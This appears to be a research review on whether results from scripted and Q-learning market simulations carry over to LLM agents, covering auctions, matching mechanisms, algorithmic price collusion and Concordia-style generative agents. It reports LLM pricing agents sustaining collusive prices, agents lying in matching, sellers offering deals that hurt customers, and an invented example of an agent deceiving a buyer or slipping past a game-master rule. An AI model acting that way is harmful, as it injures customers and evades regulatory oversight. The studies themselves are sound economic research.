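Efficiency depends on the model as well as the rule. Averaged over the five rules, it ranges from 57 per cent for Claude to 81 per cent for GPT-5, a gap nearly as large as the one between the best and worst rules. The ranking of the rules also varies by model. The call market ranks first for three models, but Claude does better in the double auction. Bargaining is the worst rule for three models but the second best for Gemini.

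The LLM agents' 71.5 per cent in the double auction, against nearly 100 per cent for the random traders, does not show that they trade worse than chance, because the two auctions had different rules. In Chupilkin's auction, each agent arrives only once per period, so a buyer with a value of 70 who arrives early and bids 50 cannot raise the bid when a seller with a cost of 65 arrives later. Gode and Sunder's traders could keep trying, and they too would have missed many trades if they had been limited to one attempt.

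When each trader arrives only once, even honest traders can fall well short of the maximum surplus. Suppose everyone offers their value or cost, accepts any offer that doesn't lose money, and arrives in this order: the 50 buyer, the 30 seller, the 100 buyer, the 85 seller, the 90 buyer, the 65 seller, the 70 buyer and the 45 seller. All eight trade, but the total surplus is 20 + 15 + 25 + 25 = 85, or 71 per cent of the maximum. Chupilkin did not run random traders under any of the five rules, so nobody knows how much of the shortfall in the LLM markets is due to the LLMs.

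The posted-price markets lost efficiency mainly because they averaged about 1.5 trades per period instead of three. In the posted-offer market, buyers choose at the same time, and if several pick the same seller, only one of them gets the unit. Four buyers choosing at random among four acceptable prices would pick 2.7 different sellers on average, whereas LLM buyers that see the same list and all choose the cheapest would pick only one. This crowding probably explains some of the missed trades, though Chupilkin doesn't report how often it happened.

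In these markets, the side that set the prices received the smaller share of the surplus. Buyers received 83.7 per cent when sellers set the prices, and only 14.3 per cent when buyers set them. This is surprising because the power to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer would be expected to help whoever has it. The agents seem to have made their offers attractive enough to be sure of a deal. A regulator who tried to strengthen one side by letting it set prices could therefore weaken it.

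### Why central clearing tolerates odd bids

Each trader in the call market only has to name one price, and the program decides who trades with whom. A poor price matters only if it changes which traders get to trade.

Suppose every buyer bids 30 per cent below its value and every seller asks for 30 per cent more than its cost. The bids are 70, 63, 49 and 35, and the asks are 39, 58.5, 84.5 and 110.5. The call market still makes the two most valuable trades and loses only the third, which was worth 5, so its efficiency is 96 per cent.

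Under bilateral bargaining, random pairing would limit even honest traders to 84 per cent on average, because the best buyer may meet the worst seller. With the 30 per cent adjustments, the average falls to 56 per cent. The bids and asks are the same as before, but here a cautious price can prevent a valuable trade because the two traders cannot trade with anyone else. The LLM agents reached almost the same figure, 56.4 per cent, although their bids were less uniform than the 30 per cent adjustments assume. Gemini reached 81.0 per cent, close to the 84 per cent expected of honest traders.

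Central clearing can still be inefficient when agents bid badly. If the buyer who values the good at 100 bids 60 and everyone else is honest, that buyer drops from first place to third and does not trade. The market then makes two trades worth 85 in total, and its efficiency falls to 71 per cent. Claude's efficiency of 63.8 per cent shows that real LLM agents can bid badly enough to cause this kind of loss.

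### Double auctions with repeated turns

A fairer comparison with the random traders needs an auction in which LLM agents can try again. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) built one based on Smith's experiments, with 11 buyers, 11 sellers, a competitive price of $2.00 and an efficient total of six trades per round. On each turn, the program randomly picked an agent that had not yet traded, who could improve on the best standing offer or accept one from the other side. A round lasted up to 300 turns, enough for each agent to have more than a dozen chances on average.

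Efficiency was still well short of 100 per cent. With GPT-5.4 mini, it rose from 79 per cent in the first round to 91 per cent in the fifth. It ranged from 58 to 83 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 36 to 67 per cent with the full-sized GPT-5.4. Each figure is an average of ten runs.

The cause was mostly slow bargaining. Agents usually improved on the best offer by a single cent, and GPT-5.4 agents mostly accepted an offer only when the gap between the best bid and the best ask had almost closed. Closing a one-dollar gap a cent at a time takes about 100 offers, so a few such gaps can use up a round. GPT-5.4 averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades per round. Gemini's agents accepted offers when the gap was still about 50 cents, and they traded more. Struski and colleagues point out that a longer round might have allowed more trades, but argue that a market that takes longer to reach equilibrium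 is less efficient in the meantime.

Random traders don't have this problem, because they never hold out for a better price, and a random bid often covers most of the price gap at once. Gode and Sunder showed that a double auction can be efficient without intelligent traders, but they did not test it with traders that bargain so patiently that they fail to complete trades. Here the efficiency of the scripted market did not transfer to the LLM agents, even though they had many turns.

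Prices also converged poorly. Struski and colleagues measured how widely prices varied around $2.00, as a percentage of that price. Among Smith's human traders, this measure fell from 11.8 to 3.5 over five rounds. For GPT-5.4 mini it fell from 27.6 to 11.7, and for the two larger models it did not fall steadily. *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs* (2024) had already reported that prices failed to converge. The same kind of measure rose from 4.17 in the first period to 20.00 in the second, although the auction in that study only recorded agents' prices and matched them whenever they crossed.

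Struski and colleagues compared their agents with people but did not run zero-intelligence traders in the same program. Adding them would take little compute, since random bids need no LLM, and would show how much of the shortfall comes from the 300-turn limit.

### Random and LLM bidders in the same market

Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026) come closest to that comparison in *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*. They simulated ten households selling spare solar power and ten buying it. Sellers could always sell to the grid for 10 cents per unit and buyers could always buy from it for 20, so any price in between benefited both. Every household submitted one price per round, and a central program matched buyers with sellers, much as in Chupilkin's call market. They ran 100 rounds with agents that bid at random between 10 and 20, with learning agents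 that mostly repeated whichever price had earned them the most, and with GPT-5 mini.

The LLM agents traded more than either of the other groups at first. The learning agents caught up after about 40 rounds, but the random bidders never did. The market's design explains why this result is the opposite of what one might expect from a quick reading of Gode and Sunder. Ten random bids and ten random asks from the same range produce only five trades on average, and traders can't try again within the round. All ten trades are equally valuable here, so missing any one of them loses the same amount, whereas the third trade in Chupilkin's market was worth only 5 of the 120.

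The amount traded was therefore similar for LLM agents and trained learning agents, but the prices differed. The learning agents' price settled at about 16.5 cents. The LLM agents' price climbed from about 14 to 18 cents and was still rising at the end, which moved most of the gains from buyers to sellers. Lotfi and colleagues attribute the rise to sellers learning to exploit buyers' willingness to accept any price below the grid's 20 cents. But a seller who misses a trade gets only 10 cents, so sellers should be just as willing to accept any price above that, and the explanation doesn't account for why the price rose rather than fell.

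Lotfi and colleagues also describe 18 cents as above the Nash equilibrium of 15. If everyone already bids and asks for the same price, though, any price between 10 and 20 is an equilibrium, because a buyer who bids less or a seller who asks for more simply loses the trade. Theory predicts that the households will trade but says little about who gains, and the two populations differed on exactly that. (Whether rising prices among sellers amount to collusion is a separate question.)

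*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) also replaced random traders with LLM agents, in a market for a single asset. For all three models tested, the average gap between the price and the asset's fair value shrank steadily as the share of LLM traders rose. The random traders ignored the asset's value, so any agent that paid attention to it had a good chance of improving on them.

Similar totals can also come from different behaviour. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes a bargaining game in which people and LLM agents earned about the same surplus, but the LLM agents made cautious concessions that others rarely refused, while people took more risks. Bayesian agents, which follow a statistical formula, earned the most by bargaining aggressively, although many of their trades failed. LLM agents concede readily in this game but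 hold out for a cent in another, so a researcher could not script them with one fixed bargaining style.

Market rules become harder to evaluate when sellers know more than buyers about what the buyers need, as car mechanics often do. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) found that the effects of market institutions were less predictable with LLM agents than with people. Sellers running on GPT-5.1 ignored the incentives created by their own profit margins and regularly offered deals on which customers could expect to lose.

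### Matching without prices

Schools, hospitals and nurseries often allocate places without using prices. Instead, applicants submit a ranking and a procedure called a matching mechanism assigns the places. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested five of these procedures with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In each trial, five agents applied for five places. The prompt gave every applicant its true preferences, everyone else's preferences and an explanation of the procedure. Taking the applicants to be students, the five procedures work like this:

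- **Deferred acceptance:** each student applies to their first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. Places become final when nobody is left to reject.
- **Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance:** the program first runs deferred acceptance. It then looks for students who held a place for a while, kept someone else out and later lost it anyway. It removes that school from their lists and runs the procedure again.
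- **Boston:** students apply in order of preference, but every acceptance is final at once. A student who fails to get a popular first choice may find the second choice already full.
- **Random serial dictatorship:** students take turns in a random order, and each gets the best remaining school on their list.
- **Top trading cycles:** each student points to their favourite school, and each school points to the student with the highest priority there. Whenever the pointing forms a closed loop, every student in it gets the school they pointed to and leaves. The others point again.

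A matching is stable if nobody would rather be unmatched and no student and school would both prefer each other to what they have. It is efficient, in the sense used here, if no student could do better without another doing worse. A mechanism is strategy-proof if no student can gain by submitting a false ranking. Deferred acceptance, random serial dictatorship and top trading cycles are strategy-proof for the students, but the other two mechanisms are not.

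Hoshino and colleagues compared these mechanisms with free negotiation, in which agents exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds and could apply, accept or reject at any time. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, story and set of preferences. Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching in at least 86 per cent of trials in every combination. Negotiation produced one in at most 60 per cent of trials when the program chose who talked to whom. It did better when applicants chose whom to contact, reaching 99 or 100 per cent in three combinations, but most combinations were below 70 per cent. Random serial dictatorship was efficient in at least 99 per cent of trials, compared with at most 46 per cent for negotiation when the program chose who talked to whom.

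These results are good evidence that matching mechanisms can improve on conversation between LLM agents. The mechanisms have an advantage over a continuous auction because each applicant submits a single ranking and the program computes the matching. Given the same rankings, and the same random order if one is used, the program returns the same matching whether a person, a script or an LLM submitted the rankings. Whether the guarantees transfer therefore depends on whether the agents rank honestly.

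### Why strategy-proofness is not enough

Overall, the LLM agents were more honest than people. For the two sets of preferences that Hoshino and colleagues compared with an earlier human experiment, 95 per cent of LLM applicants reported truthfully under deferred acceptance, against about 55 per cent of people. Under the efficiency-adjusted version, the figures were 87 and about 70 per cent. People were therefore more honest under the efficiency-adjusted version, which is not strategy-proof, while LLM agents were more honest under deferred acceptance, which is. The comparison is fairly strong because the agents received the same descriptions of both procedures as the human participants.

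Hoshino and colleagues take the lower rate of truth-telling under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism as a sign that LLM agents will exploit any weakness in the rules. Their further analysis only partly supports this. Agents that lied under the Boston mechanism often did get a better place. Under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism, lying seldom helped and often led to a worse place, so many of these lies were probably mistakes.

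Truth-telling was generally lower under top trading cycles than under deferred acceptance, although both are strategy-proof and a theory that assumes rational applicants predicts equal honesty. The comparison with the efficiency-adjusted mechanism, where lying can sometimes help an applicant, depended on the model. Gemini was less honest under top trading cycles, with truth-telling rates mostly between 70 and 90 per cent, while GPT-5.2 was usually more honest.

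Strategy-proofness guarantees that no agent can get a better payoff by lying, but an agent still has to recognise this or be honest for some other reason. It is easy to recognise under random serial dictatorship. When a student's turn comes, the program assigns them the highest-ranked school on their list that is still available, so a false list can't get them a better one.

With top trading cycles, a student who has top priority at her third-choice school can try for her first two choices without losing it, because that school keeps pointing to her until she leaves. Seeing this requires following the procedure through several rounds, and a student who doesn't see it may list her third choice first for safety. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the mechanism's complexity caused some of the false reports, though they could not separate misunderstanding from excessive strategic reasoning.

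A small share of false reports can greatly reduce efficiency. If each of five applicants is honest 87 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five are honest in only half of the trials. Top trading cycles always gives an efficient matching when everyone is honest, so a simulation with scripted, truthful applicants would have shown 100 per cent efficiency. With LLM agents, efficiency fell below 50 per cent in some job-market versions of the experiment. For two of the five sets of preferences, deferred acceptance was efficient more often than top trading cycles, although honest reports would have made both efficient every time. Someone who chose between the mechanisms using results from scripted agents could therefore have picked the wrong one.

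Memory may also partly explain the high rates of honesty elsewhere. Some agents named the mechanism and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither. Deferred acceptance dates from 1962 and has a large literature, so an LLM may repeat the recommended answer without working it out. It could not do this with a newly invented mechanism. Researchers could test this by altering a familiar procedure so that honesty is no longer the best strategy, for example by making acceptances final after the second round of applications, and seeing whether the agents adjust.

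## Do findings on price collusion among learning algorithms carry over?

In Lotfi and colleagues' energy market, the price among LLM households was still rising when the simulation ended. In a real market, a regulator might suspect the sellers of collusion. Most research on collusion between pricing programs has used Q-learners. They are a useful intermediate case between scripted agents and LLMs, partly because a researcher can read every entry in the tables they learn.

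Competition authorities already take an interest in such programs. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) lists policy papers from France, Germany, Denmark, Japan, Norway and Sweden. It also reports little evidence that firms commonly set prices with Q-learning, so the policy value of these findings depends on whether they hold for other pricing software. Some of that software now uses LLMs. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools.

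### A market with two sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, designed the market that most later studies copy. Two firms sell similar products and set their prices at the same time, over and over. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells

q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / [e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1]

The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither firm. Each unit costs 1 to make, so the firm's profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The formula gives these profits per period:

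| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| First charges 1.66, second 1.92 | 0.412 | 0.200 |

At the competitive price of 1.47, neither firm could earn more by changing only its own price. At the monopoly price of 1.92, their combined profit is highest, but either firm could earn an extra 0.075 for one period by undercutting the other. If the other firm then returned to the competitive price for good, the firm that undercut would lose 0.114 in every later period. A firm that cares about future profits would therefore keep the high price. Economists usually use "collusion" to mean high prices sustained by a threat like this.

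Each Q-learner chooses among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, and remembers only the two prices charged in the last period. That makes 225 possible situations and a table of 3,375 entries. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging price a in situation s. After earning a profit of π and arriving in situation s′, the agent updates the entry it used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × (highest entry for s′)]

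Here α is the learning rate, 0.15 in the main experiment, and δ is the weight on the future, 0.95. If the old entry is 5, the profit is 0.3 and the highest entry for the new situation is 5.2, then the new entry is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2), or about 5.04. The agent picks prices at random at first and gradually switches to whichever price has the highest entry. This typically takes hundreds of thousands of periods.

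Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain,

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

which is 0 under competition and 1 if the firms do as well as a monopolist.

### High prices and apparent punishment

The average profit gain across 1,000 pairs of agents was 0.85. Nobody had told the agents to collude, and they could communicate only through prices. When Calvano and colleagues lowered δ to 0.35, so that agents cared much less about the future, the gain fell to 0.16. That fits the theory, since a threat of lower profits later cannot deter a short-sighted firm.

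To test for punishment, Calvano and colleagues waited until a pair of agents had settled on prices, then forced one to undercut the other for a single period. The other agent lowered its price in response, and both then gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money in more than 95 per cent of cases. The researchers concluded that the agents had learned to punish cheating and then resume cooperation.

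In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same market and then froze their tables, so the agents kept playing but stopped learning. Prices were again high, averaging about 1.78, or 0.669 on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. The other agent again responded to the forced cut by lowering its price, and the cut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs.

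But other tests did not fit the punishment account. When one agent had to raise its price instead of cutting it, the other also responded with a lower price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched each agent with a script that would charge the high price until the agent cut its own, then retaliate permanently. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the agents undercut the script.

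The return to high prices was also weak evidence. Once the tables are frozen, each of the 225 situations leads to exactly one next situation, so every path must end in a fixed pair of prices or a repeating cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, all 225 situations led to the same ending, so prices would return there after any disturbance. Even in pairs with random numbers in their tables, prices returned 70 per cent of the time.

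Calvano and colleagues had seen the same thing. In 92 per cent of their sessions, every situation led to the long-run prices, which they took as a sign that the agents reliably restart cooperation. They also argued that a mechanical return could hardly explain why both firms often cut their prices further after a small undercut. That argument seems weak for a lookup table, which can lower prices before raising them without any purpose behind it.

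A single basin explains why prices come back, but it doesn't explain why the first response makes cheating unprofitable. A better plan for cheating is profitable, which is stronger evidence against the punishment account. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated each agent's best possible strategy against its partner's frozen table, allowing for every reaction. On average, that strategy earned 17.5 per cent more than carrying on as before. They also trained five pairs until the agents' behaviour was stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, and the gain in those pairs was 10.4 per cent. The high prices lasted because neither agent ever tried the better plan.

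Tran and Yu conclude that Q-learners punish price cuts. In their test, Q-learners answered a cut with one 1.3 times as large, while a firm that maximised only its current profit would have cut by 0.29 to 0.44 times as much as its rival. Their disagreement with Lopes de Moraes and De Losso is mostly about the word "punish", because both papers find that a one-period undercut loses money, and only Lopes de Moraes and De Losso looked for the best longer plan. Q-learners do seem to deter a rival that undercuts once and then returns to its old pricing rule, but they don't deter one that plans ahead.

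High prices can also arise where punishment is impossible. In one version of the experiment in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026), some Q-learners could not see their rival's price, and so could not react to a cut. Agents that kept the same partner still ended up with higher prices than agents whose partners changed. One possible reason is that agents that always meet learn from the same events. When one tries a high price, the other also earns more, whatever it charges, and both may come to overvalue the prices they were charging at the time. Only about half of the predictions that Arslan and colleagues derived from this explanation held up, so it remains tentative.

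### LLM agents in the same market

Fish and colleagues replaced the Q-learners with GPT-4. They instructed each agent to maximise its user's long-run profit and gave it the last 100 periods of prices and the notes it had written to itself. The prompt did not mention collusion or include the demand formula. Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 periods, far sooner than with Q-learners.

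The wording of the prompt affected prices and profits. Agents whose prompt included a reminder to avoid actions that "undermine profitability" earned close to monopoly profits. Agents whose prompt included the fact that undercutting a competitor usually sells more set lower prices, though still above the competitive level. This fact was not new information, since agents with the first prompt also stated it when asked. Q-learners do not take written instructions, so research on them could not have predicted this effect.

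Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found an even stronger effect of wording. Two GPT-5 mini agents that valued the future charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price. With an added instruction to avoid collusion, they charged 1.04. At that price each firm earns about a tenth of its competitive profit, so few firms would want to keep the instruction. (*Institutional AI* (2026) studies enforcement against collusion in a different kind of market, where LLM firms choose quantities instead of prices.)

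Keppo and colleagues ran their main experiments on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They counted prices as settled once the two agents' prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds. Two patient agents, with δ set to 0.95 in the prompt, reached that point after 195.1 rounds on average, so their prices had come together by about round 95. They charged 1.80, which is 22 per cent above the competitive price. That is 0.73 on the scale where the Q-learners of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reached 0.669. Two agents told to care only about the present charged the competitive price, 1.47. The high prices found with Q-learners therefore carried over to these LLM agents, as did the finding that patient agents charge more.

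The effect of adding sellers transferred less well. In the Q-learning market, the profit gain fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Among the DeepSeek agents, a third seller raised the price from 1.80 to 2.00, but the price fell to 1.63 with four sellers and 1.51 with five. Keppo and colleagues describe the last figure as 3 per cent above the competitive price, but they compare every market with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. If each extra seller adds a term to the demand formula, the competitive price for five is about 1.31, and the agents were still charging 15 per cent more than that. On the same assumption, the monopoly price for three sellers is exactly 2.00, so the three DeepSeek agents would have been charging the full monopoly price, although they may also have chosen 2.00 because it is a round number.

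### Do LLM agents punish?

Fish and colleagues think a fear of price wars helps keep their agents' prices up. To test this, they went back to earlier points in their simulations, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average, in a market where the competitive and monopoly prices are about 0.45 apart. Replacing the notes with a sentence about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. Both tests also deleted the agent's other notes, but that can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions, so the agents did respond to what the sentences meant. It is less clear how often concern about price wars affected ordinary play, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned one.

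Fearing punishment is also different from punishing, and Fish and colleagues rely on a correlation as evidence that agents punish. With the first prompt, an agent's price was 0.10 lower when its rival's previous price was 1 lower, controlling for the agent's own previous price. Tran and Yu expect a larger response from a firm that simply maximises its current profit. They also found a positive correlation, of 0.21, for an LLM agent that cared only about the present and so had no reason to punish anyone.

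Tran and Yu tested punishment directly by copying a running market and forcing a price cut in one copy. GPT-5.2 matched a 10 per cent cut in full, whereas a firm maximising current profit would be expected to match only 0.37 of it. Yet its prices looked like a cartel's in only two of eight sessions. Fish and colleagues report that the high prices they found persist with GPT-5.2. Tran and Yu's sessions lasted only 100 periods, and prices in two of them were still falling at the end, so the two papers may describe different stages of the game.

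Tran and Yu most clearly separate the prices that LLM agents reach from the strategies that produce them. They trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat choices that earned more. Agents trained against copies of themselves learned to add a fixed markup to their costs and ignore their rival, and their prices were close to competitive. Agents trained against a tit-for-tat script, which copied their last price, learned to keep prices high but did not learn to respond to a cut. Agents trained against a script that often cheated by cutting its price learned to match the cuts.

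When Tran and Yu paired agents from the second and third groups with copies of themselves, both kinds of pair charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. An observer could not have told them apart from prices or profits. But a 10 per cent cut made money in the pair trained on tit for tat, because the other agent did nothing. In the pair trained on the cheater, the other agent followed the cut and it lost money. (Only four of nine training runs against the cheater produced pairs that could enforce their prices this way, and even in those pairs a cut of up to 5 per cent tended to pay.)

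A regulator might respond to high prices by persuading one firm to try a 10 per cent discount. In the pair trained on tit for tat, the firm would earn more and so have every reason to continue. In the pair trained on the cheater, it would lose money and probably abandon the discount. A one-period discount would also fail among Q-learners, although a cleverer plan would succeed. The right remedy for the same high price could therefore depend on what sustains it.

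Q-learners and LLMs also differ in what they can discover. A price war would have been costly at first, but it would have deterred the cheating script and paid off in the end. Q-learners eventually try every price, and 49 of 50 learned to respond with a price war, though they had about thirty times as much experience as the LLMs. No LLM learned to do this unaided. In each of the nine main training runs, the LLM tried it between 5 and 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a cheat, too rarely to learn that it worked.

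### Breaking up repeated pairings

An online marketplace often decides which sellers compete with each other, so it could keep the same two from always meeting. This looks promising for Q-learners. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched frozen agents with partners from other training runs, the agents' score on the price scale fell by 80 per cent, from 0.669 to 0.134, because the high price had depended on the particular pair.

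The benefit may not last if the agents can still learn. Calvano and colleagues also matched trained agents with new partners but let them keep updating their tables. The profit gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.2, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the time the original learning took. A marketplace would therefore have to keep changing the pairs. When Arslan and colleagues shuffled partners throughout training, the profit gain, averaged over training, was 0.27 lower than with fixed partners. By the end, however, the difference had largely disappeared among agents that could see their rival's price.

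There are good reasons to expect this remedy to work less well on LLM agents. A prompted LLM hasn't spent hundreds of thousands of periods adapting to one partner. Its tendency to avoid price wars was there before the first period and will carry over to the next partner. It also settles on a price quickly. If a marketplace changed partners every 10,000 periods, Q-learners might spend most of that time getting back to high prices, while the DeepSeek agents would get there in about 100 periods. If competing firms all use the same trained model, changing partners only replaces one copy of it with another.

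The only direct test gave mixed results. Arslan and colleagues ran several small LLMs without any training and changed some agents' partners every round. Two Qwen2.5 models charged more with a fixed partner when the prompt left out the rival's price, but not consistently when it included the price. Changing partners did not stop Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B from charging high prices. None of these studies swapped partners among established pairs of stronger LLM agents, such as those of Fish and colleagues. The result of such a swap would also depend on whether the agents kept their notes from the previous market.

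### Mixing different kinds of agent

Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators could encourage competing firms to use different pricing systems. They tested several mixed pairs and repeated some of the tests with GPT-5 mini. The table shows the percentage by which prices exceeded the competitive level.

| Pair | DeepSeek | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient LLMs | 22% | 57% |
| Patient and short-sighted LLM | 10% | 36% |
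| One LLM can't see its rival's past prices | 7% | 42% |
| Larger and smaller LLM, both patient | 21% | not tested |
| Patient LLM and frozen Q-learner | 2% | not tested |
| Patient LLM and Q-learner that still learns | 8% | not tested |

The pairs with a Q-learner never met the test for settled prices, even after 1,000 rounds. In one run, the LLM agent held its price at 1.59 and wrote that it hoped to encourage cooperation. The Q-learner kept jumping between prices, and the LLM eventually cut its price to 1.51. Keppo and colleagues conclude that a Q-learner cannot interpret an LLM's cooperative signals, and that mixing the two disrupts collusion entirely.

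"Entirely" is too strong for the Q-learner that was still learning. For pairs that did not settle, the table gives the lower of the two prices in the last round, while the other rows give average prices. A lower price 8 per cent above the competitive level is no better for customers than an average price 7 per cent above it, as in the pair with unequal information.

It's also unclear whether mixing the two kinds of agent caused the low prices. The Q-learners had trained with other Q-learners, so the LLM was both an unfamiliar partner and a different kind of agent. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired frozen Q-learners that had not trained together, prices fell to 0.134 on the price scale, or about 4 per cent above the competitive price. This is close to the 2 per cent for an LLM and a frozen Q-learner. Keppo and colleagues did not report results for a pair of unfamiliar Q-learners in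 their own set-up, which would have separated the two explanations. If unfamiliarity was the cause, training two firms' different systems together might remove the protection against collusion.

The Q-learners may also have been poorly trained. Their probability of choosing a price at random reportedly decayed at a rate of 0.004 per period, a thousand times faster than in the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues. At that rate, an agent makes only about 250 random choices in total to explore a table that had 3,375 entries in the original market.

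Mixing LLMs with each other avoids these problems, and it lowered prices when the agents had different goals or information, though a difference in size barely mattered. But the effect depended heavily on the model, since even mixed GPT-5 mini pairs charged 36 to 42 per cent above the competitive price, more than two identical DeepSeek agents did. Fish and colleagues likewise report that prices stayed above the competitive level when the two firms used different pricing agents.

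Some evidence from real markets suggests the opposite. Bichler and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by 28 per cent in local markets with two stations after both had adopted pricing software. Keppo and colleagues note that margins rose only where every local competitor had adopted it, and take this as a sign that similar systems coordinate more easily. But a station without the software may just have been slower to change its prices, in which case the finding would be weak evidence about what happens when both stations use different kinds of software.

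## What do generative-agent and Concordia studies add to scripted simulations?

In the pricing experiments, a seller could only set a price. A real firm's agent could also propose a truce, complain to the marketplace or lie about its stock. Generative-agent studies give LLM agents more of this freedom, along with a memory and something like a daily life, so they are useful for finding behaviour that a script leaves out. But researchers rarely run scripted agents alongside them for comparison, so these studies are weaker evidence about transfer than their vivid details suggest.

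### The residents of Smallville

Park, O'Brien and colleagues introduced the design in *Generative Agents* (2023). They placed 25 agents in a simulated town called Smallville, gave each a short biography and used an early ChatGPT model to generate each agent's actions. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the program has to select which memories to give it each time an agent acts.

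For each agent, the program keeps a memory stream, a dated list in plain English of what the agent has seen, done and heard. The list soon grows too long for a prompt. The program therefore retrieves only the memories with the highest total of three scores, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

retrieval score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency falls by 0.5 per cent for every simulated hour since the agent last used the memory. Importance is the LLM's own rating of the event from 1 to 10, with brushing one's teeth near the bottom and a break-up near the top. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the present situation. Suppose an agent is about to meet a neighbour it quarrelled with last week. With invented figures, the quarrel might score 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.1 and this morning's breakfast 1.0 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2, so the quarrel goes into the prompt first.

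When the importance ratings of recent events add up to 150, the program has the agent reflect. The LLM generates questions from the latest 100 memories. The program retrieves memories relevant to each question, and the LLM uses them to generate conclusions, for example that a student is devoted to his research. The program adds these conclusions to the memory stream, so later reflections can build on them.

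The LLM first plans the agent's day in a few broad steps, then breaks these into hourly blocks, and then into actions of 5 to 15 minutes. As the agent acts, the LLM repeatedly decides whether to continue with the plan or react to something, perhaps by starting a conversation.

Park and colleagues gave one agent, a café owner, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, the number of agents who knew about it rose from 1 to 13. Of the 12 invited, five turned up, and three of the others said they had other plans. A scripted rumour model could produce the same spread, given a suitable chance of passing on the news at each meeting. But its agents would not decline because of other plans unless the researcher had included that possibility beforehand.

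A good deal of the design is still scripted. Park and colleagues chose the rate at which memories fade, the equal weights of the three scores and the threshold for reflection. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) also points out that Smallville's agents shared cooperative goals, so the simulation was a weak test of what agents do when their interests conflict.

### How Concordia turns words into events

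Concordia, which Google DeepMind released in 2023 and SWARM used for one of its LLM tests, is a more general framework. It builds each agent from components, pieces of code that each add a passage to the agent's prompt, such as its goal, its memories or a summary of the situation. A researcher can swap one component without changing the others. As in a tabletop role-playing game, the agents describe what they try to do, and a game master, also built from components, determines what happens.

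The table shows one invented action at each step of this process. Ana, a fruit merchant, has a box of apples, some of them bruised, and Ben has offered her 3 coins for it.

| Step | In Concordia | In a scripted model |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The game master describes Ben's offer to Ana in a sentence. | A number in a fixed input |
| Context | Ana's components add her goal and a memory that Ben rarely checks his purchases. | A fixed list of variables, such as her cost and the last offer |
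| Decision | The LLM writes that Ana hides the bruised apples under fresh ones and calls the box perfect. | A menu of accept, refuse or counter-offer, and a formula for choosing |
| Outcome | The game master decides that Ben looks only at the top layer. | A rule that a trade occurs if the bid is at least as high as the ask |
| News | The game master decides who saw what, and those agents remember it. | A fixed rule about who observes whom |
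| Score | The program converts the sale into points. | A payoff formula |

The scripted Ana could not have cheated, because cheating was not one of her available actions. In the Concordia version she can cheat, but whether she gains from it depends on the game master, which is usually also an LLM.

This weakens the argument that direct effects should transfer because the environment stays the same. If a regulator's freeze on trading is only a sentence in the game master's prompt, an agent might write something that leads the game master to allow a trade, so the freeze could fail even to stop trading. Researchers can avoid this by coding the freeze into the program so that it blocks every trade, whatever the agents write. A scripted agent is also hard to put into this environment for comparison, because a script cannot read Ana's sentence about the apples. Someone would first have to translate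 the sentence into one of the script's inputs, and the translation might determine the result.

### A contest with unfamiliar partners

The largest test of Concordia agents is a contest at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 teams submitted agents. Every team had to use the same LLM, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and could design only the program around it. Gemma 2 was small even in 2024, so agents that use current models would probably score higher.

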